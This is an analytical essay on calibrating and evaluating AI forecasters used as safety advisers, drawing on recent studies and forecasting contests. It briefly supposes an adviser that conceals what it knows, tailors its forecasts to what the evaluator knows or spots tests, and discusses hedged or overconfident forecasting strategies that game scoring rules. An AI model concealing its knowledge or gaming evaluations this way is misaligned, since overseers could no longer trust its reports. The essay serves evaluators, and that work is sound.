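| Reason for a forecast near 10% | Response to decisive new evidence | Forecasts for cases that experts can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser knows no more | Moves by the right amount | Nearly the same |
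| The evidence can't settle the question | Moves by the right amount | Experts can't tell the cases apart either |
| Training rewarded caution | Moves too little | In the right order but too close together |
| The adviser conceals what it knows | Depends on what it thinks the evaluator knows | The same, or mixed on purpose |

How far an adviser should move its estimate depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, and a new test flags 84 of them along with 116 of the 900 sound ones. When the test flags a model, the adviser should raise its probability that the model is flawed from 10% to 84/200, or 42%. Stopping at 15% would suggest excessive caution, and jumping to 90% would be an overreaction.

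Language models can overreact to new evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments and saw the results, while researchers inferred the models' beliefs from their reasoning and choices. Those beliefs changed more than a rational agent's would have, and the first batch of data replaced most of the models' earlier beliefs. A large response to new evidence therefore doesn't prove that the original forecast was carefully considered.

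Tests of how a model responds to evidence also depend on its starting confidence and on the wording. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that a model already at 100% can't go higher, so supporting evidence can't show whether the model takes evidence into account. The study also compares presenting the same information as something the model has learned and as something that someone said. A smaller response to hearsay is reasonable, but an evaluator who changed the wording between tests could mistake it for hedging.

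An adviser that hides what it knows has little reason to ignore evidence the evaluator has just given it. A harder test is to place the evidence among many files without mentioning it and see whether the adviser's forecast changes. Even this proves little if the adviser recognises that it is being tested.

In a coherence test, researchers ask a model related questions separately and compare the answers. Yuan and colleagues tested three relations. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. So should the probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Finally, an outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

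Some of these consistency tests can't detect an adviser that moves every estimate halfway to 50%. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, and it still gives a larger margin of victory a lower probability. But if a test failure has five mutually exclusive explanations, each with a true probability of 20%, the adviser would give each one 35%, for a total of 175%. The GPT-5.1 forecaster's average squared error was 0.047 for opposites and 0.224 for sets of several outcomes. Moving estimates towards 50% would produce such a difference, although adding up more answers also leaves more room for random error.

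Coherent answers can be uninformative, since the constant adviser can state 10% for a flaw and 90% for no flaw every time. In the same study, an off-the-shelf language model removed all the inconsistencies but made the Brier score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning along with its numbers, which cut the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning evidently contained information missing from the forecaster's stated probabilities, so an evaluator who suspects hedging should read it too.

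### Why an adviser might learn to hedge

Some hedging comes from how people assign blame. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), when a medical model's confidence is too high, doctors accept errors with too little scrutiny, and when it is too low, they review cases the model could have handled alone. An accepted error is easy to trace back to the model, while an unnecessary review only adds to the workload.

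A simple penalty shows how far this can push a forecast. Suppose people punish large misses so severely that the penalty is the fourth power of the distance between forecast and outcome, instead of the square. An adviser that believes the probability is q then does best by stating the p for which

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ⅓ × ln(q/(1 − q)).

The AI would state 21% when its actual estimate is 2%, and 47% when its actual estimate is 42%. The developer would pause every model. The shrinkage is consistent, so Platt scaling with a = 3 would undo it completely.

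Grading on calibration alone also favours hedging, especially when the record is short, as with the single conclave. In a sample of 50 reviews, with 40 from the sorting adviser's safer group and 10 from its riskier group, chance alone would give the sorting adviser an expected calibration error of about 0.039 on average, and the constant adviser about 0.033.

Errors in the recorded outcomes have a similar effect. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, when a fraction η of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. The forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by clamping, which means never going below

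t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

or above 1 − t. With 5% of outcomes wrong, t is 9.1%. The gain in the score is tiny, about 0.005, but an adviser that never went below 9.1% would never lead the developer to release anything. An error rate of 2.7% is enough to push t above the 5% threshold, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for questions that an automated search system resolved.

Clamping is crude because it gives all the lowest forecasts the same value. An adviser that knows the error rate does better still by stating the probability that the record will show a flaw, which is η + (1 − 2η)p. For a true probability p of 2% and an error rate η of 5%, this is 6.8%. The developer would still pause if it treated 6.8% as the true probability, but anyone who knew the error rate could convert it back to 2%.

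Real safety records probably undercount flaws, since reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw than to invent one. If half of all flaws went undetected, an adviser trained on the record would learn to state 1% and 21% for groups where the true frequencies were 2% and 42%. Its forecasts would be too reassuring, which is more dangerous than hedging.

### Vague words

An adviser can also hedge by avoiding numbers. "There may be risks" is true of every model in the worked example, at 0.1% as well as at 42%. No outcome could prove it wrong, so nobody can score it or recalibrate it.

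More precise words are only a partial solution. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated predictions and had them pick descriptions from two seven-step scales, one for how likely the event was and one for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same words for the same input. But they often chose words out of order, such as a stronger word for a lower probability, and they did much worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem. A developer should therefore ask for the number and not let a language model translate it into words.

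Hedging phrases are ambiguous, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each one by a range of perceived confidence and rewrites answers with phrases that match the intended confidence. However, language models estimated those ranges, so human readers might understand the phrases differently.

When a model isn't asked for its confidence, its hedges are weak evidence of whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones. If those error rates were used as forecasts that each answer was wrong, the resolution term of the Brier score would be about 0.008, against an uncertainty term of 0.247. When a question left out what it referred to, the models mostly asked for clarification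 or answered as if nothing were missing. They stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

### Abstention

Declining to answer is useful in the right cases. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". It maximises its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls how a model trades accuracy against wrong answers. The developer in the example can use the answer "no serious flaw" only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. An adviser trained with r = 0.5 would learn to give that answer whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right, which is far too low a threshold for this developer.

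*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. On its own, this reward would be highest for a model that never answered. In practice, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In a test of advanced science, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The model had therefore mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

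People may misread an abstention even when the adviser chooses well when to abstain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with sudden breathing failure, based on written case descriptions. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, one group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the model withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and the screen showed the message "the model defers to you".

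| On the predictions chosen for withholding | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Needless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but the clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they had without AI. They had ticked a box confirming that, when the model abstained, it might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen distracted them from that condition. Missed necessary treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the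 two groups also differed in age, sex and training.

The study always presented the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference. The clinicians also answered an online survey, with no real patients at stake. But abstention did harm even though the researchers gave the model an unrealistic advantage by using the true diagnoses to decide what it should withhold. If a safety adviser comments on some risks but not others, a reviewer might similarly assume that the risks it left out are not a problem.

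### Forced confidence

Most language model benchmarks, by contrast, give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Scoring yes/no forecasts by accuracy, meaning the share on the correct side of 50%, also creates a poor incentive. The constant and sorting advisers would both score 90%, because neither ever states a probability above 50%, so the sorting adviser would get no credit for what it knows. Tang and Chen cite studies in which training on human preferences made models more accurate but also inflated their confidence.

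Ranking forecasters by who comes first encourages a more deliberate kind of overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a contest in which a hidden coin toss affects every question. Each question has a 2/3 chance of resolving "yes" if the coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster, who can't see the coin, always states 50%, while one rival always states 2/3 and another always states 1/3. The average logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for the honest forecaster, 0.64 for the rival who guessed the coin correctly and 0.87 for the other.

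With enough questions, the honest forecaster almost never wins. Each rival wins about half the time, although its expected penalty of 0.75 is worse than the honest forecaster's. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a real 2022 contest, who structured the answers to maximise the chance of winning.

AI safety forecasts could easily share a hidden cause of this kind. Suppose a whole generation of models relies on one alignment method. If the method works, 2% of the models have a serious flaw, and if it fails, 18% do. If the method is equally likely to work or fail, the honest forecast is 10%. An adviser that always states 2% scores better than the honest one whenever the method works, and a developer who picks the top scorer will then release every model. If the next method fails, each release loses 3.6 units on average, compared with 1 for a pause.

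This can happen without any adviser planning it. If a developer compares many models with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be an overconfident model whose bet happened to succeed. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet in this way, because the models' answers aren't very consistent. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying the date from which forecasts are made, so that no single event decides every result.

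### When a wide answer is honest

If nobody can tell the 1,000 models apart, 10% is the right forecast for each of them, and an adviser that states 2% or 42% to seem useful is making the numbers up. This may well be true of some of the most important questions, such as whether an alignment method will still work in a much stronger model. An honest adviser may then give a range, say 1% to 30%, with an average of 10%.

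The range doesn't change the immediate decision, because the expected loss from a release depends only on the average. But it does indicate how much the developer could gain from investigating further. If an adviser's 10% estimate would stay near 10% after any feasible test, the developer might as well pause now. If one test could move it to 1%, the developer should consider running that test first.

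An adviser that can't improve on the base rate can therefore still help by naming the test that would settle the question. The earlier test, which catches half of the flaws, wouldn't help because the developer pauses even after a clean result. A test with no false alarms affects the decision only if it catches more than about 53% of flaws. If it catches 90%, the developer releases 910 models, 10 of them flawed, and pauses the other 90. The total loss is then 290 units, so before the cost of testing, the test saves 710, more than the sorting adviser saves.

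The adviser should also say in advance what forecast it would give after each result. For the better test, it should give 1.1% after a pass and 100% after a failure. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, is the current forecast (0.91 × 1.1% + 0.09 × 100% = 10%). An adviser that gives 10% now but would give 8% after either result is contradicting itself. If it later doesn't change its forecast as it said it would, the developer has good evidence that its caution isn't due to a lack of information.

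### People who learn from a cautious model

In the preregistered study *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), overcautious probabilities taught people better than well-calibrated ones. The 300 participants, all novices, judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures with feedback on the right answer, then 100 more, seeing a 94% accurate classifier's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged a new set without feedback or AI.

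Three groups of participants saw predictions from the same classifier. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than 80% of the pictures. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". In the first group, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 between the first and last stages. It hardly changed in the other two groups.

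This is probably because the participants were much less accurate than the classifier. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their initial answers were probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90%. Such extreme probabilities are reasonable for a classifier that is right 94% of the time, but not for a novice. The cautious version happened to show confidence closer to what the participants' own accuracy justified.

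These participants learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved more certainty. Their ability to tell blasts from other cells didn't improve measurably more than the other groups' did. The study covered one task in a single session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or carries over to experts. It also tested people after the AI was gone, whereas a developer who acts directly on an adviser's forecasts would be harmed by the same caution. The researchers warn that their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They recommend that the model's calibrated probability remain available, and that anyone who softens it for teaching say so.

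## How calibrated and how informative AI forecasts are

Measuring calibration separately from informativeness requires a long record of forecasts on questions with known answers. AI forecasters now have such records in biology, weather, finance and world events. The biology forecasting most resembles safety advice, because the models had to weigh conflicting experimental evidence and predict the result of a further experiment.

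### Judging biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on claims built from published data in three fields. A drug-response claim is that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells, a gene-knockout claim is that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow, and a genetic-association claim is that a variant in human DNA raises or lowers some trait. For each claim, the model reads up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that a further experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the claim. By design, the hidden result supports half of the claims in each field.

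One question asks whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes a study in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and another in which it raised it by a similar amount in skin cells. None of the evidence covers the drug in the stomach cells themselves. (The hidden experiment found that it did raise the gene's activity.)

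In July 2026, Igoe and colleagues put 2,000 questions from each of three fields to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both ranked the claims fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The table averages the results over the three fields. It also includes an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three versions of it, called Ibis0, that the researchers trained for the task.

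| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
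| Ibis0, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

(Calibration error and resolution are the parts of Murphy's decomposition. They don't add up exactly to the Brier score because the researchers grouped the forecasts into ten bins.)

The forecasts from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 contained useful information, but calibration error worsened their scores more than resolution improved them. Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast in one field, genetic associations, with a score of 0.202.

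Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities were too low. Hedged forecasts would have stayed near the base rate of 50%, but these were well below it. The forecasts may have reflected a different base rate. Only about 9% of measurements in the raw drug-response data show a significant effect, so predicting that most such claims will fail would be accurate for the raw data but not for a test balanced to 50%. This is probably not the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

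### Rescaling and training

Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling to every model, fitting it separately in each field on half of the questions and applying it to the other half. The average distance between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 26 percentage points to 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24 to 3.1 for Claude Opus 5. Both models then comfortably beat the constant forecast. Their AUROCs changed by less than 0.001 because rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order. The method requires questions from the same field with known answers.

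Training can change both properties. The researchers trained Qwen3 on 96,000 questions, 32,000 from each field. Two of the Ibis0 versions write out a probability p and receive the reward

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the hidden experiment supported the claim and 0 if it didn't. This is one minus the Brier penalty and therefore a proper score. The classifier outputs a number directly instead of writing text, and the researchers trained it on the logarithmic score. According to Igoe and colleagues, earlier work had used such rewards mostly for factual questions and mathematics.

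The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC in the test, but the two versions that write out their answers were better calibrated. Reasoning at length before answering helped Qwen3 before the training but not afterwards.

The last column of the table compares the trained and untrained models more fairly. After rescaling, Claude Opus 5 scores better than the Ibis0 version that reasons and is not far behind the one that answers directly. Only the classifier is still clearly ahead. Most of the advantage that the reasoning and direct-answer versions had over Opus 5 was therefore calibration, which anyone with a record of Opus 5's past answers could have obtained without training a model.

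Some of the classifier's lead reflects memorisation rather than skill at weighing evidence. On genetic associations, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and 16 pieces of evidence added only 5 percentage points. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a training question about one variant can reveal the answer to a test question about another. On gene knockouts, the classifier started near 50% and the evidence added 18 points, which is a stronger sign that it can weigh evidence.

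### A field the model has not seen

Igoe and colleagues then trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. They measured how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained, where 0% means no better than the untrained Qwen3 and 100% means as good as the classifier trained on all three.

| Field left out of training | Brier score | Improvement in calibration kept | Improvement in resolution kept |
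|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene knockouts | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier kept most of its improvement in calibration in the new field but almost none of its improvement in resolution. After training on the other two fields, it sorted claims about gene knockouts only about as well as Qwen3 had before any training. In two of the three fields, its Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast of 50%.

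Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may have transferred between fields partly because half of the claims were true in every field. A model that has learned this base rate will be roughly calibrated in any new field that shares it. But if only 10% of claims in a new field were true, and the evidence tripled the odds that a particular claim was true, the model would start from 50% and state 75%, when the correct answer is 25%.

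This result is the most worrying in the study for anyone who wants safety advice from an AI. A developer could train an adviser on past release reviews, confirm that it was calibrated and informative, and then ask it about a new kind of model. The adviser might keep giving sensible-looking probabilities after losing most of its ability to tell flawed models from sound ones. The developer would also have far fewer than 96,000 past reviews to train on.

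### Reactions to evidence

A model can reach a good final forecast without responding correctly to each piece of evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed models the evidence one result at a time and recorded every change in the stated probability. They converted each change to a change in the odds, p/(1 − p), and compared it with how often the claims turned out to be true after changes of that size. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacted.

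Every model's slope was below 1, which means they all overreacted. Qwen3 answering directly had a slope of 0.13, so when it raised its odds tenfold, the outcomes justified raising them by a factor of only about 1.3 (10^0.13). The Ibis0 version that answers directly had a slope of 0.89, the only one statistically compatible with 1. The slopes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were between these two. Random variation in the models' answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is, because the researchers took only one answer at each step.

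Variation between repeated answers can't explain the classifier's slope of only 0.41, because the classifier gives the same answer every time. It was also the least consistent of the Ibis0 versions at combining evidence. Evidence for a claim and evidence against it should together change the log odds by the sum of their separate effects, but the classifier's answers differed from this sum by, on average, the equivalent of a factor of 2.6 in the odds. A developer who judged advisers by their Brier scores would choose the classifier, but the version that answers directly would be better for a developer who planned to watch the forecast change as test results came in.

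The answer format would also matter for safety questions. The prompts asked for a probability with two decimal places, which is precise enough when half of the claims are true. But this format can't express probabilities between 0 and 1%, where the decision thresholds for catastrophic risks lie.

### Choosing the next experiment

An adviser that can't yet tell whether a system is safe may still be able to say which test to run. To measure this ability, Igoe and colleagues hid the results of all 16 experiments for each claim and had a model choose which one to reveal. They tried two approaches. In one, they simply asked the model which result would change its forecast the most. In the other, they calculated each experiment's expected information gain, which is

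uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

They measured uncertainty in bits. A forecast of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has none.

The calculation requires a forecast for each possible result of the experiment. The researchers trained a second model to imitate experimental results and used it to generate one positive and one negative result for each candidate experiment. The classifier then gave a forecast for each case and estimated how likely the positive result was.

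The first experiment chosen by this calculation reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 bits for the best model that simply answered the question and 0.023 bits for a random choice. The well-calibrated Ibis0 version that answers directly was no better than the other models when asked outright, and calibration helped only as an input to the explicit calculation.

The ratio of 2.5 between the calculation and the best prompted model overstates the calculation's practical advantage, because the same classifier chose the experiments and measured how much uncertainty they removed. The calculation was therefore optimising the quantity it was scored on. Igoe and colleagues also tracked the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer as results came in. By that measure, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead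 of Claude Opus 5. On drug responses, the calculation and Claude Opus 5 were tied even in information gain.

Information gain can also be higher for a test that changes no decision. In the worked example, the test that catches half of the flaws with no false alarms reduces uncertainty by 0.19 bits on average, while a test that flags the sorting adviser's 200 riskier models reduces it by 0.16 bits. But the developer pauses every model whatever the first test's result, whereas the second test saves 480 units. A developer who wants an AI to choose safety tests would do better to have it calculate the expected reduction in losses.

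### Forecasts of rain and Bitcoin prices

The biology test reports calibration and discrimination separately but doesn't measure how useful the forecasts are to people with different thresholds. Feng and colleagues measured this with their informativeness gap, which is the most that any user could gain by following one forecaster instead of another. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus on ten kinds of event, such as rain on a given day or a rise of $100 in the price of Bitcoin. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more useful for comparing the measures than for judging current models.

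The usual measures gave little guidance on which model to use:

| Event and model | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Gap over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain: Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| Rain: Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Bitcoin: GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 |
| Bitcoin: Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 |

For rain, Gemini has a better Brier score than Qwen but a slightly worse calibration error. For Bitcoin, the two models are almost level on both measures, and each has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50% would. Gemini does better on the informativeness gap for both rain and Bitcoin. Its largest advantage over Qwen is at a threshold of 65%, where 82% of Gemini's forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold as the observed frequency, compared with 60% of Qwen's.

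That verdict may mislead a developer worried about hidden flaws. Qwen was the more useful rain forecaster at thresholds below about 50%, with its largest advantage at 23%. On the Bitcoin question, the two models were nearly equal at low thresholds, with GPT-4o mini slightly ahead. In both comparisons, the overall winner came out ahead because it was more useful at high thresholds, and someone with a threshold of 5% would have had no reason to prefer it.

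Strict dominance at every threshold was rare, but models could still be compared despite such reversals. In more than 80% of the 60 pairs that Feng and colleagues compared, at least one of the two models trailed the other by no more than about 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, this was true of essentially every pair.

### When recalibration makes forecasts less useful

Feng and colleagues also tested six common recalibration methods. They fitted each method on 45% of the data and used the rest to check whether any user would have been better off with the original forecasts. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log odds of every forecast by the same number, did worst. In nearly half of the cases, some user lost more than 0.05 by switching to the rescaled forecasts. The same was true in about 30% of cases for histogram binning, which replaces the forecasts in each bin with the frequency observed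 there. A method that combines Platt scaling with binning did the least harm.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that perfect recalibration can never hurt a user who acts on the forecasts, because a method with one adjustable number can't fit every group of cases at once. It may worsen forecasts that were already right while improving others that were badly wrong. Suppose an adviser correctly gives 800 models a 2% chance of a flaw but gives another 200 a 90% chance when only 42% of those have one. The developer releases the 800 and pauses the 200, which is worth 480 units. The multiplier that gives the best logarithmic score is about 0.65, which lowers the 90% forecasts to 81% and raises the 2% forecasts to 7.4%.

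The Brier score improves from 0.110 to 0.097, and the logarithmic score also improves. But the developer now pauses every model, so the advice has no value. Platt scaling, which adds a second adjustable number, could match the forecasts for both groups to their true frequencies. Feng and colleagues reduced the harm from temperature scaling by adding a penalty for lost informativeness when they fitted it. A developer who knows the decision threshold can guard against this harm more simply by comparing losses on past cases before and after recalibration.

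Histogram binning can also do harm by fitting noise in a small sample or by merging forecasts that a user needs to keep apart.

### Contests against professional forecasters

Forecasting contests test newer AI systems on real questions, but usually report a single score that mixes calibration and resolution. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots, which are programs built around language models. It bases the score on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A negative score means the bots did worse.

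| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. Together with the score of −0.26, this implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The result is a tie because the contest didn't show which team was better. It is compatible with a real lead of several points for either team, but not with one as large as the 20-point lead of a year earlier.

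In the spring contest, Metaculus reports, the two teams answered the same 99 questions, all of which resolved within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't affect which bots were chosen. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly equal. A client who cared about which adviser did better more often would have preferred the professionals.

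Newer models have since replaced the ones these bots used. The spring winner used GPT-5 and several search services, and the best of Metaculus's own simple bots used GPT-5.1. That bot was the only one of Metaculus's to reach the top 20, although such bots had placed in the top ten in every earlier season. How a developer builds on a model now evidently matters a great deal. Choosing the right bots does too. Wilson reports that in the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

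The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete individually. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has about fifty questions, and in the spring people took the first two places and an AI came third. In the summer contest, a bot called laertes was leading on 20 August, ahead of two people and two more bots, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. First place is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams, though, because with so few questions and so many entrants, a bold forecaster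 can win through luck.

### Forecasts that repeat the market

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI forecasters rely on prices in prediction markets, where people bet on the same events. An AI that follows the market will also follow its overreactions to news. *Not So Fast* also cites large leads for professionals over AI on Metaculus, but the spring and summer results have superseded those figures. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

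The objection is still partly right, because an adviser's decision value depends on what the decision maker already knows, and the scores leave that out. An AI that repeated the market price would have the same calibration and resolution as the market, and could match excellent human forecasters, but it would be worth nothing to a client who could look up the price. In the worked example, an AI that copied the sorting adviser would be worth 480 units to a developer who had only the base rate, but nothing to one who already employed the sorting adviser.

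## When it is rational to defer to an AI's judgment

An AI that only repeats what a developer already knows cannot improve the developer's decisions, however well calibrated it is. This suggests a short argument against deferring to an AI because of its calibration record:

1. Deferring to an adviser pays only if it changes some decisions for the better.
2. An adviser with no more information than the decision maker changes no decisions for the better.
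3. A calibrated adviser may have no more information than the decision maker.
4. Calibration alone is therefore no reason to defer.

The third claim is the easiest to accept, because the constant adviser uses only the base rate and is still perfectly calibrated. The first two are roughly right but need some correction.

### Saving time and adding assurance

Deferring can be worthwhile even when it changes no decisions, because deciding takes effort. Suppose the developer's own reviewers can sort the 1,000 models as well as the sorting adviser does, and each review takes 0.1 units of effort. An AI that always reached the same decisions would save 100 units. The first claim therefore needs to include the effort of deciding as well as the result. Calibration alone is still not enough to justify deferring, because replacing the reviewers with the constant adviser would save the same 100 units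 of effort but add 480 units of losses from worse decisions. The developer needs evidence that the AI sorts as well as the reviewers do, and a calibration record doesn't provide it.

A second opinion reduces losses when it changes the developer's decision. Suppose the reviewers and an AI each sort models as well as the sorting adviser, and their mistakes are independent. Of the models the reviewers consider safe, the AI considers about 114 risky. Almost 12% of these have a flaw, so the developer now pauses them, and the total loss falls from 520 units to about 366. When both put a model in the safer group, the chance of a flaw drops from 2% to 0.4%, but the developer would have released the model anyway, so the extra confidence doesn't reduce losses.

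The AI's agreement with the reviewers is reassuring here only because it might have disagreed. If the AI had learned from the reviewers' past judgments and copied their mistakes, the two would agree on every model, and the chance of a flaw in the safer group would still be 2%.

### Poor use of good evidence

The second claim holds for people who make full use of their information, and many don't. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that people tend to make worse decisions on average than statistical models given the same information. An AI that read the same test results as a developer's reviewers could therefore improve on their decisions by weighing the results better. The claim still holds if "information" means what the reviewers would actually conclude on their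 own, rather than what an ideal reasoner could conclude from their files.

Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is a safe guide only when the decision maker has no relevant information that the model lacks. They give the example of a doctor who assesses a patient's skin condition remotely using a model trained on images. If the doctor has also learned something from the patient that isn't in the image, following the model's probability may lead to a worse decision, even though the probability is calibrated for patients with similar images. The loss is greatest when the model's data are uninformative about the outcome and the doctor's private evidence is conclusive, as it would be for a developer who knew which 100 models were flawed and still followed the constant adviser.

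### Combining advice with one's own evidence

A developer can treat an AI's forecast as evidence to weigh alongside its own reviewers' judgment. One that combines the two correctly can expect to do at least as well as by following either alone, so full deference looks unnecessary whenever there is time to combine them.

Combining the AI's judgment with the reviewers' is hard to do correctly, because the developer has to know how far the two overlap. Suppose the reviewers and the AI rely on the same tests and always agree, but the developer believes that their mistakes are independent. It will treat two estimates of 2% as a combined estimate of 0.4%. That does no harm at a threshold of 5%, because the developer would release the models either way. But if a flawed release were 100 times as bad as a pause, the threshold would be 1%, and the developer would release 800 models that it should have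 paused. The 16 flawed ones would cause a loss of 1,600 units, twice the loss from pausing all 800.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a published method for combining a model's probabilities with a person's answers can count the same evidence twice. In one test, the researchers combined 28,997 image classifications by 145 people with the output of a classifier whose calibration they varied. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined forecasts. In a second test, on skin lesions, a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image. Here the best-calibrated classifier did give the best combined forecasts, so calibration helped most when the human and the classifier had different evidence.

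Nalisnick and colleagues cite other discouraging results. In one study, people who saw an AI's confidence did better when that confidence was skewed than when it was calibrated. They also cite a proof that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated predictors can guarantee that the combination does at least as well as the worst of them.

Another option is to assign each case to either the AI or a person. The assignment rule must identify which of them is better on each case. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule can't always choose correctly when the person relies on evidence the rule doesn't have, unless that evidence never changes who is better. For example, a system that assigned release reviews using only test results couldn't account for which models a reviewer had come to know well during training.

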